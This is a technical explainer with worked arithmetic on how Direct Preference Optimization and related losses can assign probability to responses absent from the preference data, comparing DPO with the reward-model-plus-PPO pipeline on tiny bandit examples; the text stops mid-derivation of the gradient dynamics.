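# Small bandit and tree examples in which DPO favours responses absent from its preference data

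## Preference pairs, the DPO loss and the reward-model pipeline

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains one model to score responses and then trains the language model to produce responses that score well. DPO skips the scoring model and trains the language model directly on a fixed set of judgements. Developers adopted it widely. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models whose training used DPO or a variant of it.

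A preference dataset covers only a few responses to each prompt, and DPO can favour responses that are absent from it. Two papers show this with very small problems. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses three possible responses and a single preference judgement, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) uses a small tree of action sequences. A reader can check most of the arithmetic by hand, given some vocabulary and one derivation.

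### Bandits, policies and preference pairs

A *bandit* is a decision problem in which the learner picks one action from a list, receives a reward, and stops. In a contextual bandit, the learner first sees a context on which the reward may depend. For a language model, the context is the prompt $x$ and the action is the entire response $y$. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) point out in *From r to Q* that the original derivation of DPO treats the complete response as one action, although a language model writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. The bandit description is still good enough for reading the loss, because the loss uses only the probabilities of complete responses, each of which is the product of its token probabilities.

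A *policy* $\pi(y \mid x)$ is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The standard way to build one is the *softmax*, which turns a list of unrestricted numbers $z_y$, called logits, into probabilities:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{z_{y'}}}$$

The probabilities always sum to one, so whatever one response loses, others must gain. No finite logit gives a probability of exactly zero.

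The *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy that training starts from and is meant to stay near. It is usually the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, a pretrained language model trained further to imitate good answers. A *preference pair* consists of two responses to one prompt and a label marking which one the judge preferred. The preferred response is called the chosen response, $y_w$, and the other is the rejected response, $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose").

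Learning from pairs requires some assumption about how judges choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. It posits a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ for each response and sets

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

If $e^{r}$ is 3 for one response and 1 for the other, the judge picks the better response three times in four. Adding the same constant to both rewards leaves this probability unchanged, so comparisons can reveal only differences between rewards.

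### The reward-model pipeline

RLHF turns pairs into a policy in two steps.

The first step fits a *reward model* $r_\phi$, often the SFT network with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$ over the pairs, which makes the observed choices as likely as possible under Bradley-Terry.

The second step freezes the reward model and adjusts the policy to maximise

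$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. Both averages are taken over responses sampled from the policy. Because sampling text is discrete, gradients cannot pass through it, so practitioners use a reinforcement learning algorithm instead, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO samples responses from the current policy, scores each with the reward minus the KL penalty, and shifts the policy by limited amounts towards the responses that scored well.

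When responses are sampled from the policy, the reward model must score responses that no judge compared. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues call this one of the two main approximations in RLHF. The other is replacing pairwise preferences with pointwise rewards.

### The exact solution

For a given reward function, nobody needs PPO to find out what the best policy is, at least on paper. Define

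$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. Each response's probability under $\pi^*$ is its reference probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. A response with zero reference probability therefore has zero probability under $\pi^*$ for any finite reward.

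An invented example with three actions and $\beta = 1$ shows the calculation:

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| $e^{r}$ | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Product | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Optimal probability (product divided by $Z = 2$) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The reward of $y_3$ affects every entry in the last row. If $e^{r}$ for $y_3$ were 20 instead of 2, $Z$ would be 5.6 and the optimum would be about (0.21, 0.07, 0.71). The odds of $y_1$ over $y_2$ would still be 3 to 1.

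$Z$ is a sum of three numbers when there are three actions, but for a language model it is a sum over every possible text, so the formula was of limited use as a training method before DPO.

### From the optimum to the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues avoided the sum by solving the formula for the reward in terms of the policy. Let $q^*(y)$ be the optimal policy's probability of response $y$ divided by the reference policy's, and let $q_\theta(y)$ be the same ratio for the policy being trained.

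1. Take logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solve for the reward:
$$r(x,y) = \beta \log q^*(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

2. Subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses and cancels:
$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta \log q^*(y_w) - \beta \log q^*(y_l)$$

3. Put this difference into the Bradley-Terry model. The probability that a judge prefers $y_w$ is now $\sigma$ of an expression containing only policies.

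4. Replace $\pi^*$ by the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, so that $q_\theta$ takes the place of $q^*$, and minimise the negative log-probability of the choices in the data:
$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log q_\theta(y_w) - \beta \log q_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

This is the reward-modelling loss with the reward replaced by the *implicit reward* $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log q_\theta(y)$, which is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's. In the three-action example, the optimal policy (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) has implicit rewards of 0.405, −0.693 and 0. The original rewards were $\log 3$, 0 and $\log 2$ (1.099, 0 and 0.693). Each implicit reward is lower by $\beta \log Z = 0.693$, so the differences in reward between actions are unchanged.

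The cancellation in the second step reduces the compute DPO needs, but it also removes the only term that summed over all responses. The small examples depend on that term being absent.

DPO's equivalence with RLHF relies on a proof in the DPO paper by Rafailov and colleagues that the implicit reward can represent any reward function, up to a constant for each prompt. The proof assumes that the reference policy gives every response a probability above zero. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) states a matching result for a family of losses: a policy that globally minimises the loss on the pairs is also the optimal KL-regularised policy for some reward function that globally minimises the corresponding reward-model loss. But many reward functions nearly always fit a dataset of pairs equally well, and the result does not single one out.

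### The loss with numbers

Suppose a bandit has three actions and one preference pair, with $y_1$ preferred to $y_2$. The reference policy stays at (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), $\beta = 1$, and training has moved the policy to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2).

The implicit reward of $y_1$ is $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$, and that of $y_2$ is $\log(0.2/0.4) = -0.693$. The difference is 1.099, $\sigma(1.099)$ is 0.75, and the loss is $-\log 0.75 = 0.288$. Before training, when the policy equals the reference, both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is $\log 2 = 0.693$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same shift in probabilities would reduce the loss only to 0.640, so a smaller $\beta$ requires a larger shift to reach the same loss.

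Written out for one pair, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi(y_1)} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

and $y_3$ appears nowhere in it. Neither its probability under the policy nor its probability under the reference enters the calculation. The only link is indirect: the three probabilities must sum to one, so $y_3$ gets whatever $y_1$ and $y_2$ leave over. The loss fixes no value for that remainder.

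By contrast, the KL divergence between the same two policies has a term for every action: $0.6 \log 1.5 + 0.2 \log 0.5 + 0.2 \log 1 = 0.105$. The third term is zero here because $y_3$ has kept its reference probability, but it would change if that probability did. Tang and colleagues conclude more generally that losses on a fixed dataset do regularise the policy, but this regularisation is computed on the responses in the dataset and generally differs from the KL penalty that the derivation began with.

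### IPO and SLiC

DPO belongs to a family that Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues call direct alignment algorithms, which train the policy on preferences with no separate reward model. Two other members recur in the small examples, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) and Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC). Write $m$ for the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. All three losses are then functions of $m$ alone:

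| Method | Loss for one pair | At $m=0$ | At $m=1$ | At $m=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (logistic) | $\log(1+e^{-m})$ | 0.693 | 0.313 | 0.049 |
| IPO (squared) | $(m-1)^2$ | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| SLiC (hinge) | $\max(0,\,1-m)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The DPO loss keeps falling towards zero as $m$ grows, so if every judgement in the data favours $y_1$ over $y_2$, no finite margin minimises it. Azar and colleagues designed IPO largely to address this problem, and its squared loss has a minimum at $m = 1$. That minimum can still be far from the reference. With $\beta = 0.1$, reaching it requires the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one to grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000.

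Papers scale the IPO loss differently. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives it as $(\rho - \frac{1}{2\tau})^2$, where $\rho$ is the difference of log-ratios before multiplication by $\beta$, and the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives it as $(\beta\rho - \frac{1}{2})^2$. Each has the same minimum as the form in the table if the table's $\beta$ equals $2\tau$ for the first and twice the survey's $\beta$ for the second. The same parameter value therefore sets a different target for $\rho$ in the table's form than in either paper's.

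The hinge loss in the table is the simplified form of SLiC that Tang and colleagues use. The original method, in *SLiC-HF* (2023), adds a cross-entropy term that raises the probability of a target text, which helps keep the model near the SFT model. Results for the hinge loss alone may not hold for the original method.

Limiting $m$ limits the odds between two responses. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that the DPO and IPO losses both control how far the ratio of chosen to rejected probabilities moves from its value under the reference, but not how far the probability of a single response moves. Replacing the logistic loss with a squared or hinge loss therefore changes how strongly training separates $y_1$ and $y_2$, but $y_3$ does not appear in any of these losses.

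### Four meanings of "out of distribution"

Papers on these problems describe responses like $y_3$ as "out of distribution" (OOD). The term can refer to at least four different conditions, and authors switch between them without saying so.

- **Absent from the preference pairs.** Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues use the phrase for a response to a prompt that occurs in no comparison for it. Xu, Fu and colleagues mostly use it the same way.
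- **Absent from the fine-tuning data.** A response may be missing from the demonstrations that produced the SFT model. Lambert describes possible outputs outside the distribution of the post-training datasets, a wider category that takes in demonstrations as well as pairs.
- **Zero or tiny probability under the reference policy.** The KL penalty bears on this condition, since the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ becomes very large when the policy moves onto such a response. In the three-action example of Xu and colleagues, the action missing from the pairs also has a reference probability of zero, so two conditions hold at once.
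- **Unlike the data in content.** Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues trained summarisers on Reddit posts and then tested them on news articles, which they called out-of-distribution inputs. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the DPO summaries to the dataset's own in 36% of cases and the PPO summaries in 26%, at sampling temperature 0. That is a finding about unfamiliar prompts. It does not settle what happens to missing responses on the prompts in the training data.

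A response can meet one of these conditions without the others. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia. The fine-tuning data contain two answers, "Canberra." and "Canberra, in the ACT." One preference pair ranks "Canberra." above "Sydney.", and in another, the chosen response is a long essay by a much larger model.

| Response | In no pair | Not in the fine-tuning data | Tiny reference probability | Unlike the data in content |
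|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra, in the ACT." | yes | no | no | no |
| "Sydney." | no | yes | no | no |
| "It is Canberra." | yes | yes | no | no |
| The larger model's essay | no | yes | yes | no |
| A page of random characters | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Real datasets contain cases like these. When no SFT model was available, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues made one by fine-tuning only on the chosen responses, so the rejected responses were in the preference pairs but not in the fine-tuning data. Lambert reports that the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took chosen responses from Qwen 3 32B and rejected ones from Qwen 3 0.6B. Such pairs may well contain text that the model being trained would rarely generate.

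Whether a response's probability counts as "tiny" also depends on what it is compared with. An ordinary 200-token answer with a geometric mean probability of one half per token has a total probability of about $6 \times 10^{-61}$, so a low probability is informative only when compared with those of other responses of similar length. In a bandit whose actions are bare labels, similarity of content has no meaning, because $y_3$ resembles $y_1$ no more than it resembles $y_2$.

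An *unseen response* is one that appears in no preference pair for its prompt, whatever its reference probability or content. The *unseen mass* of a policy is the total probability it assigns to such responses. In the example above, the unseen mass is 0.2 both before and after training. For a language model it usually starts close to one, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows around $10^{94}$ different texts of 20 tokens and a preference pair contains only two responses. Many of the others are good answers, so a large unseen mass is not a fault in itself. The important questions are how the unseen mass changes during training and which responses receive it.

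## The three-action counterexample: what the loss permits

Xu and colleagues constructed a problem with one fixed prompt and three possible responses. The data contain a single preference pair, in which the judge preferred $y_1$ to $y_2$. Nobody has compared $y_3$ with anything, and the reference policy never produces it. Their table sets three policies side by side:

| Policy | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
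|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A minimiser of the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Solution of the reward-model pipeline ("PPO") | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The policy in the middle row picks the unseen response nine times in ten, and its DPO loss is zero, the lowest possible value. Xu and colleagues use this policy to complete a proof that DPO admits every solution of the reward-model pipeline, plus others. The arithmetic is correct, but how much the example shows about the difference between the two methods depends on the zero in the top row.

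### Why $y_3$ is free

Write $a$ for the policy's probability of $y_1$ and $b$ for its probability of $y_2$. The reference gives both responses 0.5, so the reference ratio in the one-pair loss equals 1 and drops out:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The term $(b/a)^\beta$ cannot be negative, so the loss cannot fall below $\log 1 = 0$. It equals zero whenever $b = 0$ and $a > 0$, however small $a$ is. The value $a = 0.1$ in the table is arbitrary. With $a = 0.001$, the loss would still be zero and $y_3$ would have probability 0.999. Only $a = 0$ is ruled out, because $b/a$ is then $0/0$.

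A few values at $\beta = 1$ show that the freedom exists all the way down, and not only at the minimum:

| Policy $(y_1, y_2, y_3)$ | $b/a$ | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1 | 0.693 |
| (0.9, 0.1, 0) | 1/9 | 0.105 |
| (0.09, 0.01, 0.9) | 1/9 | 0.105 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.1, 0, 0.9) | 0 | 0 |

A softmax policy keeps $b$ above zero, so its loss can approach zero but not reach it. At $\beta = 0.1$, even a loss of 0.01 requires $b/a$ to be about $10^{-20}$.

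The same can happen when the reference gives $y_3$ positive probability. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) consider a larger case in which no two pairs share a response, each response has its own parameter, and every reference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. They show that a policy minimises the DPO loss, in the limit, when the rejected responses lose all their probability and each chosen response keeps some. The chosen responses can keep arbitrarily little, so nearly all the probability may sit on responses that appear in no pair. Fisch and colleagues add that $\beta$ can slow the optimiser's progress towards such a policy but cannot change where it ends up.

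That remark about $\beta$ holds because the labels in their setting all agree. Suppose instead that judges compare $y_1$ and $y_2$ many times and prefer $y_1$ in three comparisons out of four. The loss then has its minimum at finite odds, $a/b = 3^{1/\beta}$, which is 3 at $\beta = 1$ and 59,049 at $\beta = 0.1$. Here $\beta$ does change the odds at the minimum, but the loss still puts no condition on $y_3$, however many times the same two responses are compared. The 2023 paper *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* states more generally that, even with unlimited data, minimising the loss recovers the optimal policy's probability ratio only for pairs that the data cover, and outputs outside that coverage can have arbitrary probabilities.

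### Theorem 4.1, premise by premise

The example completes a theorem that compares two sets of policies. $\Pi_{\text{PPO}}$ contains the policies that result from fitting a reward model to the dataset and then optimising the KL-penalised objective against it. $\Pi_{\text{DPO}}$ contains the policies that minimise the DPO loss on the same dataset. Xu and colleagues claim that $\Pi_{\text{PPO}}$ is a proper subset of $\Pi_{\text{DPO}}$, which means that every policy in $\Pi_{\text{PPO}}$ minimises the DPO loss, and so does at least one policy outside it.

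Their proof has four steps.

1. A policy's DPO loss equals the reward-modelling loss of its implicit reward. The minimum DPO loss therefore cannot be lower than the minimum reward-modelling loss.
2. Take any reward function that minimises the reward-modelling loss and build its optimal policy $\pi^*$. The implicit reward of $\pi^*$ differs from the original reward only by a constant, so the DPO loss of $\pi^*$ equals the minimum reward-modelling loss. The two minima are equal.
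3. Every member of $\Pi_{\text{PPO}}$ is an optimal policy of this kind, so every member also minimises the DPO loss.
4. The policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) minimises the DPO loss, but no finite reward makes it optimal for the pipeline, because the reference gives $y_3$ a probability of zero.

In this theorem, "PPO" means the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective, regardless of how well the algorithm finds it. The proof does not use the ground-truth reward that appears in the theorem's statement.

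Both methods must also use the same $\beta$. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) writes the pipeline's parameter as $\lambda$ and notes that the two policies are equal when $\beta = \lambda$. For example, with labels that favour $y_1$ three times in four, DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ gives odds of $3^{10} = 59{,}049$, while a pipeline at $\lambda = 0.2$ gives odds of $3^5 = 243$.

A further premise is that the reward-modelling loss has a minimiser. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) states this condition explicitly in its proof that DPO and the two-step procedure produce the same policy. The three-action example fails the condition because the same action is preferred in every comparison, so widening the reward gap always lowers the loss. Strictly, $\Pi_{\text{PPO}}$ is therefore empty here, and the (1, 0, 0) in the table is the limit of the optimal policies as the gap grows.

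In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) object that a judge who always prefers $y_1$ implies an unbounded reward under Bradley-Terry, while theoretical work on these methods usually assumes that rewards are bounded. They also object that the construction lets DPO's reward learning make arbitrarily large errors.

The DPO loss has a minimiser if the judges prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ three times in four, with the reference still (0.5, 0.5, 0) and $\beta = 1$. The best-fitting reward gap is then $\log 3$, and the pipeline has exactly one solution, (0.75, 0.25, 0). Every policy of the form $(3t,\, t,\, 1-4t)$ with $0 < t \le 0.25$ minimises the DPO loss. One of these, (0.075, 0.025, 0.9), gives $y_3$ a probability of 0.9. So $\Pi_{\text{PPO}}$ is still a proper subset of the DPO minimisers. The counterexample no longer depends on an infinite reward gap between $y_1$ and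 $y_2$, but it still depends on the reference giving $y_3$ a probability of exactly zero.

### What the zero in the reference does

Under the policy (0.1, 0, 0.9), the implicit reward of $y_3$ is $\beta \log(0.9/0)$, which is infinite, and so is the KL divergence from the reference. The equivalence proof by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues requires positive reference probabilities, so it does not cover this counterexample.

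Ordinary training also cannot reach the counterexample's policy. DPO normally starts from the reference policy, where the logit of $y_3$ would have to be minus infinity, and a finite update leaves that unchanged. A tabular policy that starts at (0.5, 0.5, 0) therefore keeps the probability of $y_3$ at zero however long it trains, and as the loss falls it can only approach the pipeline's answer, (1, 0, 0). A developer could start the policy somewhere else and use the reference only to compute the loss, but this is not the usual procedure.

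Language models build a text's probability from softmax outputs, so unless something masks a token, the reference gives every text some probability, however small. Suppose the reference gives $y_3$ one chance in a million and splits the rest equally between $y_1$ and $y_2$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the numbers for the policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) become finite:

- The KL divergence from the reference is 12.2, so the KL penalty is 1.22.
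- The implicit reward of $y_3$ is $0.1 \times \log(0.9/10^{-6}) = 1.37$, and that of $y_1$ is $0.1 \times \log(0.1/0.5) = -0.16$.

A reward model that scores $y_3$ higher than $y_1$ by 1.53, and $y_2$ far below both, would thus lead the exact pipeline to this policy, up to a negligible probability for $y_2$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge would then choose $y_3$ over $y_1$ about 82% of the time, so the gap is not extreme. Making $y_3$ ten times rarer under the reference raises the required gap by only 0.23. At $\beta = 1$ the required gap is 15.3, which is a much more serious obstacle. The pipeline therefore rules out $y_3$ completely if its reference probability is zero, but if that probability is merely tiny, the protection depends on $\beta$ and on how the reward model scores a response absent from its training data.

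Song and colleagues did find a difference between the methods that holds despite their own objections. When rewards are bounded and the compared responses are drawn from the reference policy, DPO needs what they call global coverage, meaning that the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ must stay below some constant for every possible policy. The smallest such constant is one divided by the smallest reference probability. It is 5 for a reference of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), a million in the example just given, and infinite for (0.5, 0.5, 0). The pipeline needs a bound only for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference. This difference again concerns responses that the reference rarely or never produces. But unlike in the example of Xu and colleagues, where $y_3$ never appears in the fixed dataset, any response with positive reference probability will eventually appear in a comparison here,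 because the reference supplies the data.

### With full support, the two solution sets coincide

The strict part of Theorem 4.1 is false if the reference gives every response a positive probability, at least for unrestricted reward tables and policies. The proof below is original, but it uses only identities that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues derived, and a closely related argument has been published.

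We assume that the set of responses is finite, that $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) > 0$ for every response $y$, and that both methods use the same $\beta > 0$. The reward table has one free, finite number for each response. A policy may be any distribution that gives every response positive probability, which is what a softmax with finite logits can represent. The labels are noisy, in that each response wins at least once against every response it is compared with. This ensures that the reward-modelling loss $\mathcal{L}_R$ attains its minimum. As before, $\hat r_\pi(y) = \beta \log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ is the implicit reward.

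1. For every policy, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = \mathcal{L}_R(\hat r_\pi)$. This is how the DPO loss arises.
2. Every policy is the KL-regularised optimum for its own implicit reward. Substituting $\hat r_\pi$ into the formula for the optimum gives
$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\hat r_\pi(y)/\beta} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\cdot\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \pi(y)$$
These values already sum to one, so $Z = 1$ and the optimum is $\pi$ itself.
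3. The two losses have the same minimum value, by the argument of Xu and colleagues.
4. Let $\pi$ be any minimiser of the DPO loss. Its implicit reward minimises $\mathcal{L}_R$, because of steps 1 and 3, and $\pi$ is the optimal policy for that reward, because of step 2. So $\pi$ belongs to $\Pi_{\text{PPO}}$.

Every DPO solution is therefore a pipeline solution. Xu and colleagues proved the reverse inclusion, so $\Pi_{\text{DPO}} = \Pi_{\text{PPO}}$. Step 2 requires full support because it divides by $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$.

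The numbers are easy to follow with the reference (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), $\beta = 1$, and judges who prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ three times in four:

| $e^{r}$ for $(y_1, y_2, y_3)$ | Reward-modelling loss | Pipeline optimum | DPO loss of that optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 1/3) | 0.562 | (0.72, 0.24, 0.04) | 0.562 |
| (3, 1, 2) | 0.562 | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.562 |
| (3, 1, 72) | 0.562 | (0.075, 0.025, 0.9) | 0.562 |

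All three reward tables fit the labels equally well, since no label involves $y_3$. The policy that puts probability 0.9 on the unseen response is a solution of both methods. DPO and the pipeline have the same set of solutions, so they can differ only in which one each reaches. For the pipeline, that depends on the score the reward model happens to give $y_3$.

The strict inclusion still fails when the labels are unanimous. The minimum is then reached only in the limit, but the first two steps hold for every full-support policy, whether or not it is a minimiser. If the DPO loss goes to zero along a sequence of policies, those policies are the pipeline's optima for a sequence of rewards along which the reward-modelling loss also goes to zero. This applies even to a sequence of policies approaching (0.1, 0, 0.9).

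Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove a related theorem in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. The two-step pipeline and DPO return the same policy when the reward model and the policy can express the same reward functions, the optimisation is exact, and the policy class contains the solutions. They emphasise that the two approaches have the same set of optima regardless of how many pairs the data contain or how well those pairs cover the responses. They also accept that the two-step approach usually performs better in practice, and favour the explanation that on some tasks a rule for judging answers is simpler to learn than a policy for producing them.

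This seems to conflict with *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, in which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives only if the RLHF optimum gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. That condition can fail when the reference strongly favours the rejected response. With a reference of (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), $\beta = 1$, and the same three-to-one labels, the pipeline multiplies the reference odds of 1 to 8 by 3. Its optimum therefore has odds of 3 to 8 and still gives $y_2$ the higher probability. The condition fails, but minimising the DPO loss on the same labels also gives odds of 3 to 8.

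The conflict arises because Yang and colleagues compare DPO, which pushes the odds up without limit when every label favours $y_1$, with an RLHF optimum for a fixed, finite true reward. A reward model trained on the same unanimous labels would have no finite optimum either. Their concern that a method can lower its loss and still rank the rejected response above the chosen one is reasonable, but it is about the order within a pair and has no bearing on how much probability $y_3$ may receive.

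### Where the equality fails

The proof gives every response its own reward and its own probability. Two other three-response constructions show what happens without that freedom.

In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), the policy can express only a limited family of distributions. The example uses the DPO loss for unlimited data and includes comparisons among all three responses, so none is unseen. DPO still lowers the expected true reward below its starting value, whereas the pipeline would have raised it, given an accurate reward model. Because the policy is restricted, DPO has to compromise between pairs, and how often each pair occurs determines the compromise. If the data compare the first and second responses far more often than the other pairs, DPO moves in the right direction.

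*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) gives a construction in which the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy class is again limited. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability that the pipeline assigns to the worst action, $a_3$, also approaches zero. DPO's solution is the uniform distribution for every value of $\beta$ and every reward magnitude.

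Neither of these differences between the solution sets depends on a zero in the reference policy, but both arise from limits on what the policy can express. The example of Xu and colleagues does not involve such limits. Neural networks do have them, so the equality of the two sets for tabular policies does not necessarily hold for networks.

### Contradictory labels

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues use a different dataset to illustrate that the loss leaves the probability of $y_3$ free. In it, $y_1$ is preferred to $y_2$ once and $y_2$ to $y_1$ once. They offer this as a simple instance of the general result that the loss on a finite preference dataset can have infinitely many minimisers that put weight on unseen responses.

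Let $m$ be the implicit reward of $y_1$ minus that of $y_2$. The average loss over the two judgements is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1+e^{-m}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1+e^{m})$$

and its minimum is $\log 2 = 0.693$, at $m = 0$. If the reference treats $y_1$ and $y_2$ alike, the minimisers are the policies that give them equal probability, $(t,\, t,\, 1-2t)$ for any $t$ above 0 and up to 0.5. So (0.5, 0.5, 0) is a minimiser, and so is (0.05, 0.05, 0.9).

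Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues also list (0, 0, 1), which needs correcting because the loss is undefined there: both log-probabilities are minus infinity, so their difference has no value. The policy is a limit of minimisers as $t$ shrinks towards zero, but the limit of the loss depends on the path taken. The policies $(t,\, t^2,\, 1-t-t^2)$ also approach (0, 0, 1), and along them the loss grows without bound, already reaching 2.31 at $t = 0.01$ and $\beta = 1$. The correction barely affects their point, since the minimiser with $t = 10^{-9}$ is practically indistinguishable from (0, 0, 1).

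The loss would leave $y_3$ just as free with only one judgement, as the example of Xu and colleagues shows. The second, contradictory judgement gives the loss a minimum at finite odds, so we can speak of minimisers without taking limits. If the reference has full support, the pipeline has these solutions too. For example, with the reference (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and $\beta = 1$, the reward table $e^r = (1, 1, 36)$ fits the contradictory labels as well as any other, and its optimal policy is (0.05, 0.05, 0.9).

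The contradictory example also shows that a policy can minimise the loss without being the one training produces. At the reference policy $m$ is zero, so the reference is itself a minimiser, and the gradients from the two judgements cancel. Training on both judgements together from there would leave the policy unchanged, with no extra probability on $y_3$, even though policies with almost any probability on $y_3$ also minimise the loss. Xu and colleagues call (0.1, 0, 0.9) "a solution found by DPO", but their proof involves no training run and shows only that the loss is zero at that policy. Whether an optimiser would reach that policy, or settle on some other value of $a$, depends on where the policy starts and on how changes to its parameters affect the three probabilities.

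## Which policy gradient descent reaches when every response has its own parameter

The DPO loss on one pair does not determine the probability of an unseen response, but an optimiser that starts at the reference policy still follows a definite path. For a tabular policy, which has one free logit per response, a few lines of algebra give the whole path. The derivations and worked cases below are original except where a source is cited. They assume gradient descent on all the labels at once, with a small learning rate.

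### The update

Take three responses with reference probabilities $(a, b, c)$ and one pair in which $y_1$ beat $y_2$. The log of a softmax probability is the logit minus a normalising term that is the same for every response. That term cancels when we subtract one log-probability from another, so the margin $m$ between the two implicit rewards depends only on logits:

$$m = \beta\big[(z_1 - z_2) - (z_1^{\text{ref}} - z_2^{\text{ref}})\big]$$

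The loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_1} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_2} = +\beta\,\sigma(-m), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_3} = 0$$

Each step raises the chosen logit, lowers the rejected logit by the same amount, and leaves the logit of $y_3$ unchanged. Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the corresponding gradient for any number of actions. Only comparisons that include an action change its logit.

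Suppose training has raised the chosen logit by a total of $t$ and lowered the rejected one by $t$. The three probabilities are then proportional to $ae^{t}$, $be^{-t}$ and $c$, and the unseen mass is

$$u(t) = \frac{c}{a e^{t} + b e^{-t} + c}$$

The logit of $y_3$ is fixed, but its probability changes because the denominator does. At $t=0$ the denominator has slope $a-b$, so the unseen mass rises at first only if $b > a$, meaning that the reference policy gave the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. In that case:

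- The unseen mass peaks at $t = \tfrac12\log(b/a)$, where $y_1$ and $y_2$ have equal probability. Its value there is $c/(c+2\sqrt{ab})$.
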